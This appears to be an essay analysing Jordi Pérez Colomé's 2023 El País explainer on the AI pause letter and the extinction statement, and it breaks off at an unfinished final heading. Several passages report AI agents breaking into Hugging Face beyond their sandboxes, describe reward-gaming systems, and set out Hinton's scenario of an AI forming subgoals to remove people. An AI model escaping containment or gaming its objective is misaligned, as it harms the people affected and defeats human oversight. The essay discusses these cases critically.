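# Jordi Pérez Colomé's reporting on the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

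## The warnings of 2023 and the article that explained them

Jordi Pérez Colomé is a technology reporter at the Spanish daily El País. In early June 2023 he published a long explainer, *Why are the people who pushed for artificial intelligence now signing so many…* (2023), about people who had spent their careers building AI and were telling the public that spring that it might end in catastrophe. Most of the warnings came in two texts. In March an open letter, the pause letter, called on AI labs to stop their most ambitious training runs for at least six months. At the end of May the one-sentence extinction statement put the risk of human extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

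At about the same time, Pérez Colomé wrote about AI's effect on journalism rather than the risk of extinction. *La influencia de la IA en el periodismo será grande* (2023), published in the Spanish journalism review Cuadernos de Periodistas, argues that AI will change journalism a good deal and that nobody knows how much. Much of the essay is about mistakes. He asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to summarize the 1989 final of the Copa del Rey, Spain's football cup, in the style of the writer Francisco Umbral. It produced a florid paragraph in which Real Madrid beat Barcelona and Carlos Valderrama danced on the grass. Real Madrid did win that final, but against Valladolid, and Valderrama never played for Madrid or Barcelona. Pérez Colomé admits that he believed the story until he spent five minutes checking it. Further attempts gave the finalists as Barcelona and Real Sociedad twice, then gave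 the right teams but the wrong scorer four times. When he typed that his boss would fire him if the information was wrong, the reply included an apology, advice on looking for a new job and another error.

He thought it more likely that later versions would fix such errors, or that skilled users would learn to live with them, than that the tool was useless. He urged colleagues to work out how much of their own output a machine could already draft, such as reports on a football match, the death of Mick Jagger or an online press conference. He expected no newsroom job losses in 2023, because organisations adapt more slowly than technology does. In the essay he worried about accuracy and work, and did not mention the end of the world.

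### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March and came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training, for at least six months, any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. Meanwhile, labs and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content and legal liability for harm. Its stated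 reason was an "out-of-control race" among labs to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control.

"More powerful than GPT-4" is a vague threshold, and the institute addressed this within days. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for a system's power, so that a pause could apply to runs above a fixed amount.

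EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* lists the signatories in order, starting with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, then Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, Elon Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the institute he founded. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted 1,125 names early on, including three researchers from Google's AI lab DeepMind but none from OpenAI. By 5 April the total was above 5,500, according to an agency report in the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio de Antofagasta (2023), and the Future of Life Institute's page now shows 31,810. A few of the earliest names were false. The letter leaked onto social media before its embargo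 ended, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that some people had appeared on the list "incorrectly and maliciously".

Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the March letter. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, and he was still working for Google that month. On 1 May he announced that he had left. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he said on Twitter he had left so he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He denied leaving to criticise the company and said it had acted very responsibly. He worried about convincing fake images, lost jobs and machines that outthink people. He had once thought such machines were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer did.

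On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists two other witnesses, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the pause letter. A senator asked Altman about his greatest fear. According to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*, he answered that without proper regulation the industry could do the world significant harm: "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He added that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent that.

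Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, released the extinction statement. The 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It ranks the risk as a priority but gives no probability or date, does not explain how extinction would happen, and includes no call to halt any activity.

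The Center for AI Safety kept the extinction statement short on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose, who reported *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies, while a list of 30 interventions would dilute the message. He also wanted to correct the belief, common even among AI researchers, that only a handful of people held such fears. He said many people held them but expressed them only in private. The center therefore lists "common knowledge" among the statement's purposes, so that worried experts can see how many others are worried too.

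More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. The first five names are Hinton, Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists as signatories Russell, executives from Microsoft and Google, professors at Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. It notes that no leader from Meta, where LeCun ran AI research, had signed. Meyer pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) that Musk and Wozniak had not signed either. The press release treats present harms, such as misinformation, as a problem to address at the same time.

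### The explainer and its answer to "why two?"

The English edition of El País carried the explainer on 3 June. It opens by running through these events, with a sentence each for the pause letter and Hinton's resignation, and Pérez Colomé's account of both is known from this article. The rest of it answers five questions:

1. What needs regulating?
2. Why are there so many manifestos?
3. Is all of this a smokescreen, meant to keep lawmakers busy with the distant future?
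4. Does the old story about the end of the world apply here?
5. What if the fears are justified?

The fifth gets the most space because Pérez Colomé had asked ten academics who had signed to explain themselves. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor who replied, recommended the article on Twitter as "nuanced and comprehensive" and noted that for some reason he had the last word.

Pérez Colomé writes that industry leaders Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Hinton (who had by then left Google) signed the new statement but not the March letter. The letter had called for a moratorium, and, he writes, "Evidently, these companies don't want to pause their research." He says the statement's other signatories were a small part of the 31,000 people, mainly academics, who had supported the letter. He also describes an email of 19 May in which the Future of Life Institute invited signatories to "join Hinton,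 Bengio and Amodei" and called it "essential to normalize and legitimize debate on the most serious risks of AI".

The email is the most valuable part of the passage because it shows that people were collecting names eleven days before publication, for a purpose close to the one stated on the Center for AI Safety's page. The main point about the company leaders also stands. Meyer drew the same contrast on the day of the statement, writing that the new text "gets rid of that contentious pause business altogether" and left the companies' future options open.

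"Evidently", though, introduces an inference. The explainer settles on unwillingness as the explanation and cites nobody for it. Altman had said he disliked the pause letter because it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The Future of Life Institute thought lab leaders would welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep training, which a commitment by all the labs at once would relieve. These explanations can all be true, since a chief executive may want everyone to slow down, refuse to slow down alone, and think the letter badly drafted.

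The article's description of the remaining signatories is less reliable. Roose reported that the statement went first to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and then to several of the major labs, where employees added their names. The pause letter had few signatures from those labs. The center's list includes Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and John Schulman of OpenAI, and Shane Legg and David Silver of Google DeepMind. Bengio and Russell signed both texts, and the email of 19 May presumably brought in others from the March list, but the article's description of four newcomers and a remnant of the March academics leaves out a large group of AI company staff.

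### Where it departs from the documents

The explainer's most consequential mistake is about what the pause letter asked for. The English text says that the signatories wanted "research into AI to be halted for six months", and near the end describes thousands of researchers who believe "that research should be paused". The letter asked only for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said that this "does not mean a pause on AI development in general" and called for research to continue on making existing systems safer and easier to interpret.

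Others made the same mistake. Terrasa (2023) wrote in *Cómo regular el auge de la IA*, published in the Madrid daily El Mundo on 4 April, that the letter sought to halt research ("la investigación") for six months. In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Russell complained that some people took the letter for a ban on AI research. El Mercurio de Antofagasta published the correct version in Spanish a day after El Mundo's article.

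The error weakens Pérez Colomé's argument. A halt to AI research would have stopped work in university departments, including those of many academics who signed. The actual request applied to what the Future of Life Institute called "a very small pool of actors", the few labs able to train something larger than GPT-4. OpenAI and its closest rivals were the obvious members. If the explainer had described the request accurately, readers could have seen why the heads of those companies found the extinction statement much easier to sign than the pause letter.

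The explainer also presents the pause letter as the work of more than 30,000 people "led by" Musk and Wozniak. They were its most famous signatories, but they did not lead it. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and other AI experts, and with the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else learned of it only when asked to sign. Nor did the letter have 30,000 signatures in March, since the count had only just passed 5,500 in the first week of April. Describing Musk and Wozniak as the leaders creates a false contrast between the two texts, with businessmen in front in March and scientists in May. Bengio was at or near the top of both lists of signatories.

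More surprisingly, the explainer never names the Center for AI Safety. The only organisation it links to either text is the Future of Life Institute, which it calls "the promoters", so a reader could easily conclude that one group had organised both. El País (2023) had credited the center in its news report of 30 May.

The remaining errors are small. Anthropic's chief executive is called "Daniel Amodei", which is confusing because his sister Daniela, the company's president, also signed the statement. Hinton's first name is misspelled "Geofrrey". Altman's warning to the Senate becomes "everything can go very wrong", which drops the "if" at the start of his sentence and reads as if it had been translated into Spanish and back. These errors are in the English version, and a translator or an editor may be responsible for some of them.

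## The critics' case: too early, self-interested and distracting

The explainer does not distinguish between three complaints about the warnings: that they came too early, served the companies whose chiefs had signed them, and drew attention away from present harms. Each needs its own evidence, and they are not always compatible. Yann LeCun thinks the fear of extinction is baseless, but he does not think the companies gain by spreading it. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him calling it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

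### Too early

On the day the extinction statement came out, LeCun wrote on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because "it doesn't exist yet". He added that discussing how to make it safe was premature "until we have a basic design for even dog-level AI". Pérez Colomé paraphrases him as saying that it is difficult to regulate something we do not yet understand, but LeCun was writing about engineering and did not mention regulation.

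The objection has some force as a point about engineering. Safety measures depend on how a machine works, and people who try to secure a machine that nobody has designed will probably work on the wrong parts. Laws written for an imagined system may likewise burden harmless products and miss the dangerous ones. But if the design arrives quickly, waiting may leave no time for the safety work. So the strength of the objection depends on how far off the ability is, and on whether a recognisable earlier stage, such as LeCun's dog, will come first and give warning.

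The explainer cites Sam Altman in support of LeCun. It quotes an interview in which Altman said that a system unable to "discover new fundamental science" cannot be a superintelligence, and that OpenAI would have to extend its GPT models in big ways that it was "still short on ideas for". Altman agreed with LeCun that something was missing but, unlike him, did not conclude that it was too early to discuss safety. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which OpenAI posted on 22 May, he and two colleagues wrote that AI systems might conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and that "we can't just be reactive".

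By late 2026 AI had made discoveries of the kind Altman described, at least in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settle 372 major open problems, according to *Open No More*, a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems that are too hard to solve exactly, no efficient algorithm can find even slightly better approximations than a standard method does, unless P = NP. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and told him that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". Another result in the release answers a question that Aaronson and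 a colleague posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most specialists expected.

In November Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ranks as the year's most important result in the field so far. The proof concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. To find the permanent, you take every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiply the entries in each choice, and add up the products. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products, which makes a shortcut possible, so a computer can find it quickly even for a large table. The new proof shows that no such shortcut exists for the permanent if the computation uses only addition and multiplication. For a table with *n* rows, the number of operations must grow at least as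 fast as $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, which eventually overtakes every fixed power of *n*. The proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, although mathematicians had spent years preparing to attack the problem with it.

Few experts predicted this. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and checking them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he concedes that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He still expects P versus NP, the most famous open question in the field, to need techniques that AI will not come up with on its own. He also notes that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received.

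These results badly weaken the claim that such ability is remote. Altman had given no date for the missing ideas, and within three years machines were finding new mathematics. LeCun's yardstick is flawed for a different reason, because it assumes that AI gains abilities in the same order as animals. An AI system can now settle questions that defeated specialists for decades, whether or not it understands a room as well as a dog does. Anyone who put off thinking about safety until AI matched a dog's understanding would have missed this advance.

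But the proofs do not show a danger of extinction. Altman named something a superintelligence must be able to do, but a system can do it without being a superintelligence. Mathematics is also unusually safe, because a person poses the question and a proof checker such as Lean, which can verify a formal proof line by line, rejects a wrong answer before it does any harm. An extinction would require a system that acts in the world against people's interests and defeats their attempts to stop it. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is evidence of ability, but very little evidence that a system would act this way or could defeat those attempts.

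LeCun has kept his conclusion but changed some of his reasons. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park, 2026), a report for the Korean site iNews24, covers his remarks in Seoul on 12 October. LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have accumulated. He thinks that machines will need a new kind of system to understand the physical world, and that progress will be too gradual for a superhuman AI to appear suddenly and take control.

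The exception for software is large. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone directing the attack. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and that the "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable". He may be right, but he was discussing how to make AI safe, a discussion he had thought premature in 2023. His diagnosis is also less reassuring than he suggests. If agents can do serious damage while following instructions, people need to get both the instructions and the containment right, and keep doing so as the agents become more capable.

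### Self-interested

The explainer's smokescreen argument is that large AI companies would rather have politicians discuss a distant doomsday than pass laws that hamper their business now. Pérez Colomé bases this argument on events in the last ten days of May 2023.

Pérez Colomé starts with OpenAI's post *Governance of superintelligence*. In his summary, Altman and his colleagues "asked everyone to stop worrying about current AI models" and to legislate for future danger instead. This overstates their position, since OpenAI also wrote that "we must mitigate the risks of today's AI technology too", which the explainer leaves out. But the proposal did suit the company, because it invited strict control of products OpenAI did not yet have and light treatment of the ones it was selling. Above a high threshold of capability, an international authority modelled on the nuclear watchdog IAEA would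 be able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Below the threshold, companies would be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The post described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies and said that society's likely ways of handling them seemed appropriate.

In London, on a tour of European capitals, Altman said OpenAI might withdraw from the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which the European Parliament was about to vote on. One proposal would have made companies such as OpenAI disclose copyrighted material in their training data. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. Pérez Colomé sets this episode beside the talk of superintelligence, where Altman welcomed the idea of a future regulator even though he objected to the regulation the EU was actually preparing.

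The third piece of evidence is the companies' access to policymakers. Margrethe Vestager, the European commissioner for competition, made public her meetings with Altman and Dario Amodei just after announcing a voluntary code of conduct for AI. Jake Browning, a philosopher of AI at New York University, said in the explainer that if lawmakers believe AI models are incomprehensible, they will need "experts" from the companies to help regulate them. The meetings show that the two chief executives got a hearing, but they are weaker evidence of a diversion, because the ideas Vestager listed (watermarks, external audits and feedback loops) all apply to existing products.

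Browning made his best point about the EU, which he said threatened the companies because it ignored the hype and judged the consequences, "treating these new models as services". A regulator that takes that view needs no theory of superintelligence to ask whether the information is reliable, whether the company respects copyright and the right to be forgotten, whether AI search will create a monopoly, and whether the marketing is honest. Browning thought the models did badly on every count.

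The charge of self-interest doesn't require anyone to be lying. A chief executive can sincerely fear a future system and also prefer light rules for the current one, and the company benefits either way. This is the strongest version of the argument, but it doesn't show whether a claim is false. Self-interest is only a reason to check the claim with people who have nothing to gain from it, and many of the academics who signed had no company to protect.

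Seventeen days after the explainer, records of OpenAI's dealings with European officials emerged that support part of the suspicion. Perrigo (2023) obtained them through freedom of information requests for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told the Commission they were worried that the Act would class general-purpose systems as "high risk", a label that brings strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September OpenAI followed up with a seven-page white paper, in which it argued that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." The company also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that could pass as human work, and it asked for exemptions for some uses in education and employment.

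The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment and gave providers of large general models fewer duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who reviewed the white paper for Perrigo. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so nobody can say how much OpenAI influenced the result.

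The documents establish the motive, because they show that OpenAI wanted lighter rules for its existing products while its chief executive called for regulation in public. They do not show that OpenAI used warnings about extinction to get those rules. The white paper predates ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement, and in the passages Perrigo describes, OpenAI relied on ordinary arguments about its safety policies and the usefulness of its tools.

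The talk of extinction did not stop the EU's AI Act either. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The main ones, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), are to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with systemic risks, which include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of human control. A summary is less than the full disclosure some rights holders wanted, but Altman's company now has to publish one. The law covers both copyright and loss of control, so legislators did not have to choose between Browning's questions and the signatories' fears.

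The Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office can also demand documents and order changes, according to a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Gao also reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, which supports some of Browning's worry about dependence on the companies.

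In June 2026, Parliament adopted amendments that delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and education. The rules will now apply to most such systems from December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from August 2028. The smokescreen argument would predict this sort of delay to present-day protections, but the stated reasons were different. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates and finds the changes largely cosmetic, describes a debate about simplification, lighter burdens and European competitiveness. Companies can argue for weaker rules on those grounds without mentioning extinction.

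### Distracting

The campaign could be a distraction even if every signatory were sincere. The angriest critic to make this accusation is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had warned about bias and other dangers in language models. The explainer reports that Google then fired her. She asks where the people now worried about humanity were when she and others raised the alarm about real damage and faced a backlash. The campaign looks to her "almost like a coordinated cyberattack to distract us" from holding the responsible organisations to account.

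Émile Torres, a philosopher who has spent years studying theories of human extinction, explains how the distraction might work. People focus on AI instead of the companies building it, and wait for a "mysterious, extraterrestrial mind" that some law of technological progress will supposedly deliver. In this view, nobody is choosing to build AI, and the companies get "a kind of free rein". This is a good criticism of much that people wrote in 2023, but it fits the pause letter poorly because the letter asked the labs to stop.

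Both also attack the idea's origins. Gebru describes a movement decades in the making, with the same billionaires behind OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. She names the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, as its ideological father. She cites his discussion of "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people having more children could threaten humanity, and a racist statement he made about the intelligence of Black people. The statement comes from a mid-1990s email, for which Bostrom apologised in January 2023, which the explainer omits. Torres calls the movement's hopes for the future a utopia that "super-privileged rich white guys" devised and now want to impose on everyone else. Torres says its transhumanist members believe that survival will require a digital mind superior to the human brain.

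The criticism based on the history of AI funding has some substance. According to a Salon article (2024), no group did more to speed up the race to build human-level AI than the people who feared it, some of whom founded the companies or provided crucial early funding. That is a serious charge against their judgement and a reason to doubt that they should set everyone else's priorities. It also helps explain why Gebru sees the warnings as hypocritical. But a prediction can be true even if its origins are discreditable. Somebody who rejects everything Bostrom has written about intelligence still has to work out whether people can control a system more capable than they are.

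A *Nature* editorial of June 2023 also makes the distraction argument, saying that talk of doomsday encourages investment in AI firms, weakens the case for regulating them and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The AI Now Institute excerpts the editorial in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Amba Kak, the institute's director, says that letters from industry leaders draw "boundaries around who counts as an expert". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that disagrees with the editorial, mentions discussions of the subject in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government's AI Safety Summit that November.

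In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk makes ordinary people care less about present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States; the second, in May, had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain; the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. They assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

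Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As one would expect, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, with coefficients of 0.28 and 0.25 on a five-point scale in the first and third studies. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, where a negative number would be a sign of distraction. The figures in brackets are p-values corrected for the number of tests, and values below 0.05 are conventionally considered significant.

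| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

One of the six results suggests distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms lower, though the difference narrowly missed significance. It disappeared in the larger third study. Across all the groups in that study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi conclude in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a more careful claim than the one in their title.

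The experiments are good evidence against the idea that readers who learn about extinction forget about bias or misinformation. But even as evidence about readers, they have limits. Five headlines are very little compared with months of coverage, and by 2024 the control group had lived through that coverage too. The main measures also let people rate every danger highly at once, while the critics' claim about distraction concerns what happens when attention is scarce.

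Legislators have a limited number of hearings, staff and votes, lobbyists compete for all of them, and whoever is invited to testify helps decide what counts as the problem. A legislator could still be concerned about biased hiring software and use the year's only AI bill for something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, interprets the result in the same way, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. To settle that, someone would have to count the hearings, staff and research money that went to each kind of risk before and after May 2023, and estimate where they would have gone if nobody had published a warning.

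## Why the signatories said they signed

In the last part of the explainer, Pérez Colomé considers that the signatories might simply believe what they signed. Company interests can't explain, for example, why an astrophysicist in Belgrade would sign a warning about AI. El País asked ten academics why they had signed, and Pérez Colomé quotes eight of them.

The group is small and lopsided. All eight work at European universities, half of them at Oxford or Cambridge, and only three specialise in computing or AI. Pérez Colomé doesn't explain how the newspaper chose them, what the other two said, or which text each person had signed. The last omission matters because somebody could take extinction seriously and still oppose a pause. *Why They're Worried*, a 2023 paper by two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, identifies one of the eight, Alessandro Saffiotti, as a signatory of the pause letter.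 Eight answers can show what the arguments were, though not how common each view was among thousands of signatories. Pérez Colomé sorts the answers into four groups: the speed of development, ignorance of how the systems work, prudence under doubt, and a refusal to let other problems draw attention away from this one.

### Speed and ignorance

Pérez Colomé calls speed "perhaps the basic fear". Andrew Briggs, an emeritus professor of nanomaterials at Oxford, told him that the danger of machines causing extinction had recently "seemed fanciful", but that progress was now accelerating so fast that people urgently needed to find safety measures. His example was ChatGPT, but that is weak evidence of acceleration, because a single product can make years of gradual work look sudden. Juan Pavón, who teaches software engineering and AI at Madrid's Complutense University, made an argument that holds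 even if progress is steady. He said that developers are building large models faster than anyone is learning to understand them, and that a system with so many interacting parts can have effects nobody wanted or foresaw.

Saffiotti, a computer scientist at the University of Örebro in Sweden who has worked on AI and robotics for more than 30 years, also said that "we don't really understand" systems such as GPT-4, and yet people might let them make critical decisions about power plants, financial transactions or even weapons. His argument depends on people giving the systems such decisions, because a chess program that nobody understands is harmless as long as it can only play chess.

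Henning Grosse Ruse-Khan, a law professor at Cambridge, went further and said there was no realistic way of predicting, "or even guessing", AI's consequences. Taken literally, this undercuts the warnings as much as the reassurances, because someone who cannot guess the consequences has no basis for expecting them to be bad. Saffiotti's argument is better because he describes how things could go wrong.

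Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, gave Struckman and Kupiec a more technical account. A designer specifies an objective, and the system finds whatever scores best, which the designer cannot know beforehand. The students give the example of a racing game, in which a program that has to maximise its score may drive in circles collecting coins and never finish the course. Geoffrey Hinton fears a version of this with much higher stakes. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he warns that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if no one gave it a malicious goal.

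### Three bullets in a hundred

To explain the third reason, prudence under doubt, Pérez Colomé asks readers whether they would pull the trigger of a gun with three bullets in a 100-round magazine. (A revolver with 100 chambers would fit better, since a real magazine would feed one of the three bullets straight into the chamber.) Even if we don't know whether the gun exists, he writes, the natural response is to try to get the bullets out.

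He gives no source for the number three, but the arithmetic is simple. To find the expected loss, multiply the size of a loss by its probability. With about eight billion people alive and a 3% chance that all of them die, that is

$$0.03 \times 8\ \text{billion} = 240\ \text{million deaths}.$$

This is an average. In 97 cases out of 100 nobody dies, and in the other three everybody does. At a probability of 0.1% the expected loss is still eight million. A precaution is worth taking, on this reasoning, if

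$$C < (p_0 - p_1) \times L,$$

where $C$ is its cost, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of disaster without and with it, and $L$ is the loss. Cutting the risk from 3% to 2.9% would be worth eight million lives, before counting anyone not yet born.

The danger would also accumulate if every new generation of AI models carried its own independent 3% risk of human extinction. The chance of surviving ten generations would be $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%, and the chance of surviving 23 would be slightly below one half. James Koppel, a software researcher who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind.

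The comparison with a gun makes the decision look easier than it is, because you can open a revolver and count the bullets, but nobody can work out the odds that way for AI. "We have very little idea of the probabilities," said Edoardo Gallo, an economics professor at Cambridge. He was "pretty sure" that the risk of extinction from AI in the next 100 years was very low but not zero. His faculty repeated both judgements on its website.

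Hinton gives a much higher number, a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within the next few decades, according to Constantin (2026), *'We're creating alien beings'*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called that figure "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. A month earlier he had told the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable guess but that nobody knew how to make a proper estimate, in an interview covered by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听*, 2026). He also said that an estimate of only 1% would be silly.

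The argument doesn't depend on an exact probability, because precaution is justified across a wide range of probabilities, but it does require some evidence. If a large enough loss justified action against any risk above zero, people would have to guard against every catastrophe that anyone could invent. The reasons Saffiotti and Barto gave distinguish AI from an invented danger, and they deserve more attention in the debate than the percentages do.

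The gun analogy also leaves out what people might give up by being cautious. Someone who doesn't pull the trigger loses nothing by it, but AI developers are trying to make something valuable, and the signatories know it. Several told Struckman and Kupiec that they hoped for new drugs, cures for cancer or fusion energy. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent one in every hundred deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so a six-month delay would lead to 300,000 more deaths. To make up for that, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about one in 27,000. That is a small reduction, but a pause could fail to achieve it if other labs kept training or if everyone wasted the six months. The case for a precaution depends on how much of the risk it removes, and you can't work that out from an estimate of the total risk, however frightening.

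Pérez Colomé asks about pulling the trigger, but his answer is about unloading the gun. The pause letter was about the trigger, since it asked a few labs to pause for six months. The extinction statement was about unloading the gun. It asked the world to make reducing the risk a priority, which could mean paying for research and inspections and would cost much less than stopping. He uses the argument to explain the statement, and it supports the statement better than it supports the letter.

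Bojan Arbutina, the Belgrade astrophysicist, added that a mistake might be irreversible. The threat "may be exaggerated", he said, but if it isn't, "we won't have time to reconsider it". He suggested that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see insects or even bacteria. His point about time holds without that comparison, because people can usually abandon an unnecessary precaution, even if they regret having taken it, but they can't recover from extinction.

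### Browning's denial

Jake Browning, the New York University philosopher who suspected the companies of hype, did not sign and would not accept even the "very low" risk that Gallo saw. He told Pérez Colomé that superintelligence makes no sense as a concept and that nothing called AI "poses an existential threat". In his view, people who mistakenly believe language is the core of intelligence will naturally think a talking machine is close to superhuman intelligence.

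As a reply to anyone who was frightened mainly by ChatGPT's fluency, this is good. But it takes near certainty to cancel the argument from small probabilities. Imagine a reader who is 90% sure that Browning is right and otherwise accepts Hinton's lower figure of 10%. For that reader, the chance of extinction is

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01,$$

or 1%, exactly the level at which Koppel would stop. Browning's two reasons do not justify so much confidence. There may be no single scale on which a machine could be superintelligent, but a system could be dangerous because it was very good at hacking or at designing viruses, whatever philosophers decided to call it. And since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the case for worry has depended much less on how well machines talk. The break-in still falls a very long way short of extinction, so it doesn't refute Browning,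 but it makes a flat denial harder to defend.

Browning was not alone. In July, Fortune (2023) reported on an open letter whose signatories, mostly based in Britain, declared that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity". They said AI would be a force for good if people got the critical decisions about it right. Although they rejected the extinction statement's premise, they wanted much of what many of its supporters wanted, including strong regulation and international collaboration.

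### "All the risks"

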